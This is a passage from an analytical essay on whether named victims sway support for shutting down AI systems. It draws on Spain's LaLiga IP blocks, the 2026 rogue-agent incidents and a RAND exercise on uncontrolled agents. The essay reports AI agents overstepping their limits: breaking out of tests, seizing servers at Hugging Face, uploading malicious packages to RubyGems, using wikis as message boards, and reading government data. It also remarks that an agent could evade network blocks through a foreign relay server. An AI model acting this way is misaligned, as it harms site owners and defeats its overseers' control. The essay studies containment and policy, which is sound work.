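Nobody in the original case had a strong reason to defend the unrelated websites. A parliamentary question in the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house, lists six defendants, all internet operators. Two belong to Telefónica, the parent company of one of the claimants. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Crisis* reports that when the first blocks caused outages in February 2025, Telefónica's Movistar and another operator, Digi, said they were complying with court orders.

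OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* gives the best count of the damage. OONI is a nonprofit whose volunteers run an app that tests whether they can reach websites. It treated an address as blocked if more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed within an hour while fewer than 1% failed from Frankfurt, or if Digi had intercepted the connection. Between January 1 and June 1, 2026, it found 7,441 such addresses. Of 9.2 million popular domain names, 554,507, or about 6%, pointed to them. Cloudflare carried 90% of those names. During most matches, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses cut off more than 400,000 names at once.

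Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad* points out that Cloudflare paid for part of this work, although OONI says it reached its conclusions independently. The figure includes the pirate sites, and it counts domain names, not people who lost something. The blocked sites included the Australian Senate, a court in Bergamo and Australia's register of people who have barred themselves from gambling, which few people in Spain need during a match. Mediafax's *Mii de site-uri din Spania dispar de pe internet*, drawing on Euronews, reports a more serious effect, repeated trouble at Redsys, which processes online payments in Spain. Some of the affected shops did not know that the football blocks were the cause.

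### The people and firms that reporters named

Bustos (2026) reports in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* that Olivier Maras, a consultant in the town of Pego, had been without access to his business for 115 hours in October 2026. The headline quotes the complaint that everybody knows what is happening and nobody fixes it.

Álvaro Lozano, a software engineer, was launching a campaign for an event and needed people to fill in an online form, but they saw a notice about LaLiga's anti-piracy measures instead. Qué!'s *Tebas ha perdido* (2026) reports that the notice bothered him most, because it made him look like a criminal. Nobody had suspended his account or accused him of anything, yet he suffered some of the same embarrassment as the customers whom Meta wrongly accused.

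Video game developer Borja de la Osa documented the blocks for weeks. Xataka's *Un desarrollador español ha descubierto que su videojuego funciona perfectamente en España* reports that on 12 days between August 15 and September 6, 2026, providers blocked addresses in the range his game used, once for eight hours. He rented a small server in Germany for four euros a month, and the game now sends its traffic through that server if it gets no answer within five seconds.

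An association of affected site owners has tried to add up such losses. By May 2026, owners had declared €1,825,762, and the association had verified more than €1.3 million by its own method, which requires the blocked domain, the dates, and figures on traffic and sales. Qué! calls the total conservative because owners who never learned why their sites had failed could not submit a claim, though those who did may have overestimated their losses.

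### What the courts said

Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, asked the Barcelona court to annul its judgment. The court refused on March 26, 2025, and no appeal was possible. LaLiga's *Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona upholds the judgment* (2025) quotes the court as finding that nobody had proven any damage, "nor is such damage identified, nor quantified". The court added that the challengers had not asked to present evidence of damage, and it rejected their claim that the blocking was indiscriminate.

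According to the parliamentary question, however, Cloudflare and RootedCON attached several reports on the harm. Both accounts could be correct if the reports described outages without quantifying anyone's loss. The published quotation comes from LaLiga, which won and had reason to choose the most damaging sentence.

The challengers then appealed to Spain's Constitutional Court, which hears only cases with special constitutional significance. In December 2026 it declined to hear RootedCON's appeal because it lacked that significance, according to a LaLiga statement in Infobae's *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026). ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also declined to hear Cloudflare's appeal and did not rule on the merits.

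Politicians did take up some of the victims' cases. In August 2025, deputies in the Congreso de los Diputados (2025) asked whether blocking Transporta'm, a citizens' project, had violated the right of access to information, and whether the government would help people claim compensation. The Gobierno de España replied that the operators were carrying out court judgments. On April 29, 2026, the Congress approved a non-binding initiative calling for "technological proportionality" in court-ordered blocking, as CyberInsider's *NordVPN wins early court victory against LaLiga's VPN blocking campaign* reports. That September, Bustos (2026), in *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos*, described both the government and the judiciary as refusing responsibility for the harm to third parties.

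The blocks returned with the new season, and on August 15, 2026, providers blocked about 550 addresses at once. *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (Camiña, 2026) quotes a comparison of the blocks to a power company knocking out a neighborhood's transformer to stop one illegal connection. After the Constitutional Court's refusal, LaLiga said it would continue to protect its broadcasting rights.

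### Why Microsoft gave the domains back and LaLiga kept blocking

| | No-IP, 2014 | Spain, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders in the news | Mostly a total | Maras, Lozano, de la Osa and others |
| Blocked company's place in court | Defendant | Outside the original case |
| Who could end the block | Microsoft | LaLiga or a court |
| Proof of harm | Microsoft admitted outages | Court found none proven in 2025 |
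| Effect on the target | Criminal networks went down | Piracy through Cloudflare continued |

The outcomes of these two cases were the opposite of what the identifiable victim effect would predict. The No-IP takedown, whose victims were mostly known only as a number, ended in two days, while Spain's blocks, which have named victims, have lasted more than 20 months. But a longer takedown gives reporters more time to find the people it hurts, so the Spanish blocks would have collected more names even if names made companies back down sooner. The cases show only that several named, blameless victims were not enough to stop the Spanish blocks. Sympathy for them reached parliament, but its non-binding vote could not lift a court order.

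No-IP could itself be seen as an identified victim, a small company wronged by a much larger one. But Cloudflare was also identified, and far better known, and it still lost.

Legal standing explains more. Microsoft had sued No-IP, so No-IP could respond in the same court. Microsoft had also obtained only a temporary order, without the other side present, so it expected to have to defend an outage that went beyond what the order allowed. In Spain, Cloudflare and RootedCON entered the case after the judgment was final and had to persuade the same court that it had been wrong. No judge made Microsoft return the domains, but No-IP's standing allowed its lawyers to threaten a court challenge, and Microsoft gave way before they had to bring one.

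A second Spanish case allows a closer comparison because LaLiga and Telefónica again sought the blocks. In February 2026 they obtained orders requiring NordVPN and Proton VPN, whose services route a user's traffic through other countries, to block 16 pirate sites. LaLiga then asked a court in Córdoba to fine NordVPN for not complying. According to TechRadar's *NordVPN wins crucial legal battle in Spain over La Liga piracy fines*, the court refused on May 19, after NordVPN had shown that blocking whole addresses harms legitimate sites. NordVPN was a party to the case and brought technical evidence, and it did better than Cloudflare had. The comparison cannot separate the effects of those two advantages, and refusing to fine a company is a smaller step than ending a national blocking scheme. NordVPN also notes that the main proceedings are still to come.

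Proof of loss came too late for the Barcelona case, which the court decided in March 2025. The owners' association published its total in May 2026, and OONI's measurements followed in June. Better evidence might not have changed the outcome. LaLiga says that piracy costs Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year, while the owners' declared losses come to about €1.5 million a year if they cover the 15 months from the first blocks. The blocks would therefore outweigh the declared losses if they recovered about a quarter of 1% of what the clubs say they lose. This calculation favors LaLiga, since it accepts the league's own estimate and leaves out visitors and every owner who did not file a claim. Still, a judge who compared the two sums might side with the league.

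LaLiga had more to lose by stopping than Microsoft did, and this difference is more relevant than the strength of the party seeking the block. LaLiga recently sold its domestic broadcasting rights for over €6 billion, and a buyer pays less for matches that people can watch for free. Microsoft's settlement let it stop the outage and still keep the malicious names out of use. Strength explains little by itself, since Microsoft was far larger than LaLiga and backed down anyway, and Cloudflare was strong enough to take its complaint to the American government, as TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard* reports.

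Effectiveness doesn't explain why Microsoft gave up the domains while Spain kept its blocks, since Microsoft's takedown worked and piracy continued in Spain. The league's president, Javier Tebas, blamed Cloudflare, telling AP that more than 35% of the piracy of LaLiga matches in Spain ran through the company despite the blocks. Project DISCO, which argues the technology industry's side, concludes instead that pirates simply move to other addresses. Tebas gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the 35% doesn't show how much the blocks reduced piracy.

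The difference that best fits both cases is whether someone could remove the offenders without affecting anyone else. No-IP was able and willing to switch off 22,000 hostnames and leave millions of others running. In Spain, Cloudflare could in principle cut off a pirate site by name, but Cloudflare and LaLiga accuse each other of refusing to cooperate. LaLiga points to Google and Amazon as companies that do help, while Cloudflare says it regularly works with rights holders and that LaLiga has shown no interest.

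### Blocking the addresses that rogue agents use

A hosting company that closes accounts on its own machines is in roughly Microsoft's position. It receives the complaints, can reverse the decision on its own, and can be sued by customers under their contracts. But its problem is harder to resolve than the No-IP case, because its staff cannot yet tell the 300 customers from the 9,700 agent-run accounts. If it backs down after two days, as Microsoft did, the agents will return along with the customers.

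A government that ordered internet providers to block the addresses where agents were running would be following the Spanish arrangement. The owners of other sites at those addresses would have no contract with whoever chose what to block and no part in the case. Spain's experience suggests that such a block could last through years of complaints from identifiable, sympathetic people.

Blocking might not stop the agents, though. De la Osa's game needs five seconds and a four-euro server to get around a block, and an agent could do the same. A shop owner who does not know why customers can't pay on Saturdays will not think of doing this.

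## The rogue agents of 2026 and the people who were named

The four-link argument for expecting resistance assumes that only the bystanders of a shutdown are identifiable. But an agent that has already harmed someone also has an identifiable victim, and sympathy for that victim should make people more willing to shut the agent down. In 2026 the public had many chances to react this way. OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected them. Officials cited the best-known victim, the AI company Hugging Face, when they demanded tighter control of OpenAI's tests. The shutdowns that followed fell mostly on unreleased models, and reporters covering them seem to have named no customer who lost anything.

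### Whom the agents harmed

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked it for about two and a half days during a test that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Soon afterwards, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' data, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The people most clearly affected were its security staff, who spent two weeks dealing with the aftermath, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

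Earlier, in May, agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes ready-made code for the Ruby programming language. They uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal the keys that its users publish with. RubyGems found no evidence that the theft had succeeded, but TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* quotes researchers who could not rule out that it had. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had been carrying out benign tasks.

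Other agents used small websites as message boards. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, reports that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a German wiki over three months, or 160 to 200 a day, while a volunteer moderator tried to remove them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, counts at least 12 more affected sites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that these included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal sites of Polish technology workers, but identifies the owners only by occupation.

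Of the victims here, the teacher would make the best subject for a charity appeal but lost the least. ITPro compares what happened to these sites to spam. The July attack did far more damage, but it hit a technology company.

The people with most at stake may be the hardest to identify. California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the agents' targets, probably referring to the same incident. A patient whose records an agent has read loses no access and notices nothing, so they cannot complain to a reporter unless the government tells them what happened.

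In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own investigation. It found that agents it believed were OpenAI's had made edits, almost all in test areas that ordinary readers don't see, and had tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. The Foundation found no compromised data and said that the work of detecting and undoing such activity falls on its volunteers and security staff. It did not name any of these people or anyone who had needed the data service during the outage.

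On October 20, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a mathematics test for AI. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy service and a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

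| Victim | Harm | When it happened | When the public learned about the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | Over 2,000 malicious packages | May | September |
| Wikimedia's data service | Heavy traffic, perhaps part of an outage | May | October |
| Hugging Face | Agents' code on 41 servers | July | July |
| Epoch AI | Probing and over 36,000 requests | October | November |

A customer who loses an account can complain publicly the next morning. Only Hugging Face came close to that speed, disclosing the attack within days, on July 16. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. The public waited four or five months to learn that an AI company's agents were involved in the RubyGems and Wikimedia incidents.

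Most victims have never been publicly identified. OpenAI found that its agents had used accounts on four outside services, but it told the owners privately and did not name them. Fortune (2026) could name Modal Labs, a computing services company, because Modal itself said that an agent had entered its systems. During tests, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta got into the systems of at least eight other organizations, which neither Tom's Guide nor ITPro names. Publicity can help a locked-out customer get an account back, but a company that admits to a break-in risks losing customers, so many will prefer to stay quiet even if their story would help the case for containment.

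### What OpenAI, Hugging Face and RubyGems shut down

After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated the model responsible, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access, The Decoder reports. The model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. In late August the company was still pausing some model work and delaying its next model, Astra. These measures slowed OpenAI's work and cost it money, but nobody's files or business depended on the prototype. Customers waiting for Astra lost early access to a model they had never used. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, product functionality or service availability, according to IBTimes UK.

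ITPro notes that Anthropic also stopped testing models after its own incidents and later resumed under new rules. This pause, too, affected the developer.

Hugging Face closed the routes that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked stolen credentials. It urged its users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let their software use the site. This would take each user little time, but the total across all users could be large. Some users may also have had datasets that relied on the closed routes. Help Net Security mentions no complaints from users.

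RubyGems came closest to a suspension that affected bystanders. It closed new registrations to everyone for four days, which locked out developers who had nothing to do with the attack. But RubyGems could not have listed these developers, since they had never registered. They lost nothing they already owned and could come back the following week. Joe Thomas, by contrast, had customers waiting when Meta disabled his Facebook pages.

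The person the press named, Maciej Mensfeld, was on the defenders' side. He works for Mend.io, a company that helps secure RubyGems, and he announced the attack and the closure on X. The Hacker News' *RubyGems Suspends New Signups After Hundreds of Malicious Packages Are Uploaded* (2026) quotes him calling it "a major malicious attack" but quotes nobody who wanted to register.

RubyGems had to act without knowing whose agents they were. The Nightingale Collective, the nonprofit that traced the packages to OpenAI, understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. If RubyGems had known in May, it could have asked OpenAI to stop the agents, and newcomers might have been able to keep registering. Naming a victim helps to contain an agent only if somebody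 also knows where the agent is running or who is responsible for it. Otherwise, the victim has to protect itself in ways that burden its own users.

### Using Hugging Face to argue for containment

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, responded to the July attack by asking OpenAI to stop all the tests that had led to it until the company could show it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He asked a court to order changes to its practices and make the company give up any profits gained through the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the allegations.

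Bonta's introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins with Hugging Face and returns to it repeatedly. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks. Bonta describes several other incidents only by type, such as attacks on "informational websites". Hugging Face thus represents dozens of unnamed victims, much as Rokia represented millions of hungry people. But a lawyer would probably have started with Hugging Face anyway, because OpenAI and independent investigators had published detailed reports on that attack, so the choice is weak evidence that sympathy for a named victim influences officials.

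The lawsuit also gives statistical victims an advocate, which they lacked in the other disputes. Senator Scott's office could help Joe Thomas because he gave his name and signed a form. Bonta needed no such signature because he sued on behalf of the people of California. He claims, among other things, that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which under California law must affect a community or a considerable number of people. He can therefore argue for people who might suffer in a future attack without identifying any of them. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe tests could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than the tests are worth to society. The hosting company should make the same kind of comparison between its 300 customers and the 500 people it could protect.

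California has a lot to lose if the case slows OpenAI down. Its AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But nobody can yet say which Californians would lose a job or a public service if that investment fell, so the people containment would harm are as hard to identify as the people it would help.

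OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI did not argue in its defense that customers would suffer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier argued that the future is safer if power is widely distributed. That argument could support an objection to shutdowns on behalf of users, but they made it about people in general.

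Hugging Face did not campaign to shut down OpenAI's models either. The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", and OpenAI says the two companies have continued to work together on the investigation. A locked-out customer's story usually supports what the customer wants, which is to get the account back. The victim of an agent may want repairs, information or a good relationship with the agent's developer, and then other people have to argue for a shutdown.

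The best evidence that a named victim encourages containment comes from the timing of OpenAI's response. Its agents had already flooded RubyGems in May, and California alleges that its models accessed Australian government data in June. OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded earlier to warning signs, and it deactivated the prototype only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. However, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and if it missed them, it never had to decide whether to act. The July attack was also more serious than anything else OpenAI says it has found, so the company might have reacted as strongly if the victim had stayed anonymous.

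Nobody seems to have tested how the public reacts to an agent's named victim. The closest experiments are only modestly encouraging for defenders of a shutdown. Fiona's story in the pandemic study did not reliably persuade people to accept restrictions, and a hacked company is likely to attract less sympathy than she did. Anger at a named culprit might also have an effect, as it did in Small and Loewenstein's punishment game, but people would probably direct it at OpenAI more than at the agents. Bonta encouraged this when he blamed the attack on OpenAI's culture and dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok".

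### Fifty people advise a president

A government facing agents that had spread around the world would have to consider a much larger shutdown than OpenAI's. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND exercise about such a decision, which they ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with groups of 11 to 14 people. The participants played the committee of top officials that advises the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

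Each exercise lasted two hours. It began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was behind it. The second half was set a week later, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack, were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Nobody knew what the agents were trying to achieve.

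Participants in all four groups wanted to shut down machines the agents might have infected and cut off vulnerable infrastructure before the agents could reach it. They preferred targeted shutdowns to switching everything off, but doubted that the government could carry them out. It would need to know which machines were at risk and get help from the companies that made and ran them, including companies abroad. All four groups also wanted to cooperate with China and to counterattack. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

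Participants did consider harm to ordinary users. They expected their emergency measures to have "significant secondary socioeconomic impact" and asked for estimates of it. They also wanted plans that would spare US residents from catastrophic effects. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into products in advance. But because they were uncertain about further attacks, participants moved towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Smith and colleagues do not describe any group rejecting a shutdown to protect people who would lose service.

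Two groups also discussed how the public would respond, worrying first about panic and later about people acting on their own. Some participants thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that civilians could wreck systems needed to end the crisis.

The exercise is weak evidence of how the identifiable victim effect would influence real officials, because nobody in the story had a name. The 26 dead appeared only as a number, and the participants had asked for an estimate of how many people would lose power or medical care but did not have one. No hospital director called during the meeting to plead for an exemption. The participants also knew their advice would affect nobody, and most had not held government jobs.

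RAND plans to run the scenario again with changes, which would make a direct test possible. Some groups could receive a note about a named dialysis patient whose clinic depends on a data center due to be isolated. Others could read about the family of one of the 26 people killed, and the rest would get only the figures. If names matter as the experiments on giving suggest, the note about the patient should make groups less willing to isolate the data center, and the one about the family should make them more willing.

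### Before anyone has been harmed

The hosting company could name an agent's victims only after the agent had harmed them. If it suspends the 10,000 accounts tonight, the 500 people it protects will remain statistical victims, and none of them will learn that they were in danger. If it waits, they will lose their files and become identified victims, some of whom may talk to reporters.

If the company waits for public support, the agents would harm about 70 people a day, or about 500 a week. If one victim in 50 is willing to speak publicly, the company would have to let about 150 people lose their files, over roughly two days, before three spoke. Even this assumes that victims know at once that an agent was responsible, but at RubyGems that took months to establish.

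The Hugging Face breach shows how the argument changes if a company stops an agent early. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If OpenAI had stopped its agents then, Hugging Face would not have been harmed, and Bonta could not have cited the attack in his complaint. Anyone who lost work because of the pause could have called it an overreaction, and OpenAI could have defended it only by describing what its agents might have done next.

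A company can reduce the influence of named people by deciding in advance when to act. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. A victim or customer is unlikely to become a news story in that time. The rule suits OpenAI's internal agents because pausing them usually doesn't cut off outside customers. Under the same rule, a hosting company that needs a week to sort its accounts would have to suspend all 10,000. It could do so before any customer complained, but would have to keep the accounts closed for a week while some of the 300 told their stories.

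More precise controls would put fewer bystanders at risk. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The last option could cut off every employee at once, as Anthropic's suspension did at Belo.

Some people would be both victims of an agent and bystanders harmed by the effort to stop it, such as a baker whose hosting account is hijacked by an agent and then closed by the company. A reporter could use the baker's story to show why the agents must be stopped or why the suspension is unfair. The company can make the first version more likely by telling the baker immediately that an agent was using the account. A baker who hears nothing for a week can talk only about lost orders and an unanswered appeal.

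## How much resistance the experiments predict: a worked estimate

How a reporter tells the baker's story matters only if it changes what people think of the suspension or what the company does about it. Nobody seems to have measured either. With a few assumptions, we can use the effect sizes from the donation experiments to roughly forecast public opinion, but they are much less useful for predicting what the company will do.

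### From an effect size to a percentage

Suppose that 60% of the public would support the hosting company's suspension if news reports gave only the number of customers locked out. Reports that also named one of those customers might lower that figure. To estimate by how much, assume that people's willingness to accept the suspension follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve and that everyone above a certain threshold supports it.

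1. If 60% of people are above the threshold, it lies 0.253 standard deviations below the average.
2. The average effect in the 2016 meta-analysis *The identifiable victim effect* was an r of .05. This converts to a d of 2 × .05 / √(1 − .05²), or 0.10. If naming a customer lowers everyone's willingness by that much, the average is now only 0.153 standard deviations above the threshold.
3. On a normal curve, 56.1% of people are above a threshold in that position.

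Support therefore falls by about four points, which means one supporter in 15 changes sides. The table shows the same calculation for other effect sizes.

| Effect of naming | Where the figure comes from | Support, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.004 (r = .002) | The meta-analysis, corrected for unpublished studies | 59.8% |
| d = 0.10 (r = .05) | The meta-analysis, uncorrected | 56% |
| d = 0.26 | Letters for the housing charity in Pittsburgh | 50% |
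| d = 0.5 | A "medium" effect, slightly below the laboratory game with numbered students | 40% |
| d = 0.9 | The original Rokia experiment | 26% |

The proportion effect does not change this calculation. Whether or not the customers are named, the 300 of them are a larger share of their group than the 500 people spared are of theirs, so any advantage this gives them is already part of the 60%.

### Which row to believe

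The bottom three rows come from small experiments, and the only recorded replication of Small and colleagues' Rokia study failed. The top row may be too low, because the method behind it gives weight to models with no effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method's assumption about the likely size of a real effect can also pull the estimate towards zero. The largest effect consistent with the failed replication is a d of about 0.11, which would also lower support for the suspension by about four points. For donations, then, the evidence favors something between no effect and the second row.

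Moving from donations to policy opinions adds more uncertainty than the choice between those two rows. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built and tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy has failed. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading a ready-made story, writing one made the problem feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But support for the policy rose by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. Shifts of those sizes against the suspension would leave it with 54% or 39% support.

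Part of that gap may come from the questions, since Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes with two items in the funding experiment and seven sliders in the satellite experiment. Their participants also imagined themselves as the victim, which is closer to fearing the loss of one's own Google account than to feeling sympathy for a stranger.

The ready-made stories are a better model of a news report. The science funding story described a girl whose cancer was cured by an immunotherapy. Both experiments also had a group that wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, so subtraction gives the effect of reading alone. Readers of the girl's story supported science funding 0.06 standard deviations less than the unrelated-writing group, and readers of the satellite story supported satellite security 0.13 standard deviations more. With about 300 people in each group, chance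 could explain both differences. Applied to the hosting case, these differences would put support between 55% and 62%.

A story may be unusually persuasive on the shutdown of rogue agents, because few people have a settled opinion about it. Writing a personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the ready-made story among participants who knew little about science funding, but it made almost no difference among the rest.

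Who the victim is could reverse the effect. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, ran an experiment on immigration policy with a general-population sample, using news stories that differed only in whether they identified the victims. Identification increased support for policies that would help the victims only when the victims were very similar to the reader, and it reduced support when they were dissimilar. Local news favors the locked-out customer, since a Denver station will usually feature someone from Denver. A national audience would include many people who have little in common with the owner of a dog daycare.

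The experiments with Ruth and Rokia that measured support for government aid directly found no difference, but they could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.22 or larger. An effect of that size would cut support for the suspension by about nine points, and the experiments could have missed a smaller one. The best guess from all the evidence is a fall of one or two points. Four points is plausible, and a fall of more than ten would be surprising.

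### Polls on pausing and shutting down AI

The 60% was an assumption. Pollsters have often asked Americans about stopping or controlling AI, but they do not seem to have asked about a shutdown in which ordinary users would lose something.

Support is highest for having the means to shut AI down. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on AI, reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters agreed in June that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6% disagreed. The institute paired most of its policy questions with the strongest objection to each option, but it asked this one as a plain agree-or-disagree statement and did not specify how the switch would work. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human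 control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

If naming a victim had a d of 0.5, the 86% would fall to 72%, still a large majority. But it is easier to agree that a switch should exist than that someone should use it tonight on 10,000 accounts, so support for an actual shutdown may be lower.

Support for a pause varies much more:

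- Of the four options in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of adults chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.
- In a CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, 52% wanted advanced AI paused until Congress adopts safety rules, while 32% wanted development to continue so that the country would not fall behind China, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.
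- Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence.
- In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from a group that campaigns for such limits, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe.

Some of the gap between 30% and 68% comes from differences in who answered and when, but wording alone can move opinion a lot. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters two versions of a question about banning local data centers. The ban got 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centers with safety rules. That 19-point difference is almost five times the shift predicted from an r of .05. A hosting company would therefore probably help its case more by explaining what the agents will do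 during a week of checking than one customer's story would hurt it.

A small shift matters when opinion is evenly divided. A d of 0.10 would lower the 52% in CNBC's poll to 48%. People who support something in general may also oppose it when they can see its drawbacks. In the same poll, nearly 55% of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home. Someone who approves of off switches might similarly object to using one that would take down their local clinic's website.

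### The public, the locked-out and the people who decide

The forecast so far is for the general public. It does not fit the locked-out customers or the people who make the decision, and both groups could also resist a shutdown.

The 300 customers already know who has been harmed, so they learn nothing when one of them is named. They are also too few to affect a poll. In a country of 60 million, a survey of 1,000 people has about a one in 200 chance of including any of them. They matter because their stories may be widely publicized. If each story independently has a 1% chance of wide publicity, the chance that at least one gets it is 95%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 26%.

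The public's average response is a poor guide to how the executives, officials or judges who decide will respond, partly because of how the victims are selected. Researchers usually choose a victim before knowing how people will respond, whereas an executive deals with whichever of the 300 stories has spread furthest. That story will probably be more moving than most, or come from a customer with unusually good connections.

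The same average can also come from very different reactions. A d of 0.10 could mean that everyone's willingness drops by a tenth of a standard deviation, or that one person in 20 has a drop of two standard deviations and nobody else changes. A uniform drop would reduce public support for the suspension by about four points and a concentrated one by about three, so a poll could hardly distinguish them. For a single executive, the concentrated version means a one in 20 chance of a near-complete change of mind. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which writing a personal story mostly affected people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had little to do with them.

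When a small group decides, the same shift in each member's view can produce a larger shift in the outcome. If seven managers vote independently on the suspension and each has a 60% chance of supporting it, a majority will approve it 71% of the time. If naming a customer lowers each manager's chance to 56%, the majority will approve it 63% of the time, so a four-point change in each person becomes an eight-point change in the outcome. But managers in a meeting influence each other, and one forceful colleague who has read the baker's letter may have more influence than this calculation assumes.

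Seeing the estimate of 500 should push the managers the other way, as joint evaluation did in the donation experiments. Unlike newspaper readers, they also think about contracts, lawsuits and lost business. Those concerns might lead an executive who feels no sympathy to reverse a suspension, as Anthropic may have done with Belo.

Researchers have rarely tested people who hold power. In one exception, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) had nearly 500 legislators from 49 American states read about food deserts, areas where healthy food is hard to buy. The researchers reported that a story's focus may influence legislators' support for a health policy, but only under certain conditions. However, the legislators were answering a survey, without constituents calling them.

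Lawmakers also name laws after victims. PsyPost's *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* reports that, according to academics, such laws often do little to reduce crime and rely on a highly sympathetic victim and an easily identified villain. A story about a lockout can cast the baker as the victim and the hosting company as the villain.

### An experiment that would settle the point

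Nobody appears to have tested directly whether naming bystanders changes support for shutting down AI systems. The closest evidence comes from experiments on laws named after victims. In the first experiment that PsyPost describes, 112 students read the text of a real bill to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention. If the researchers split the students into two equal groups, they could reliably have detected only effects of about d = 0.53 or larger, five times the effect forecast here.

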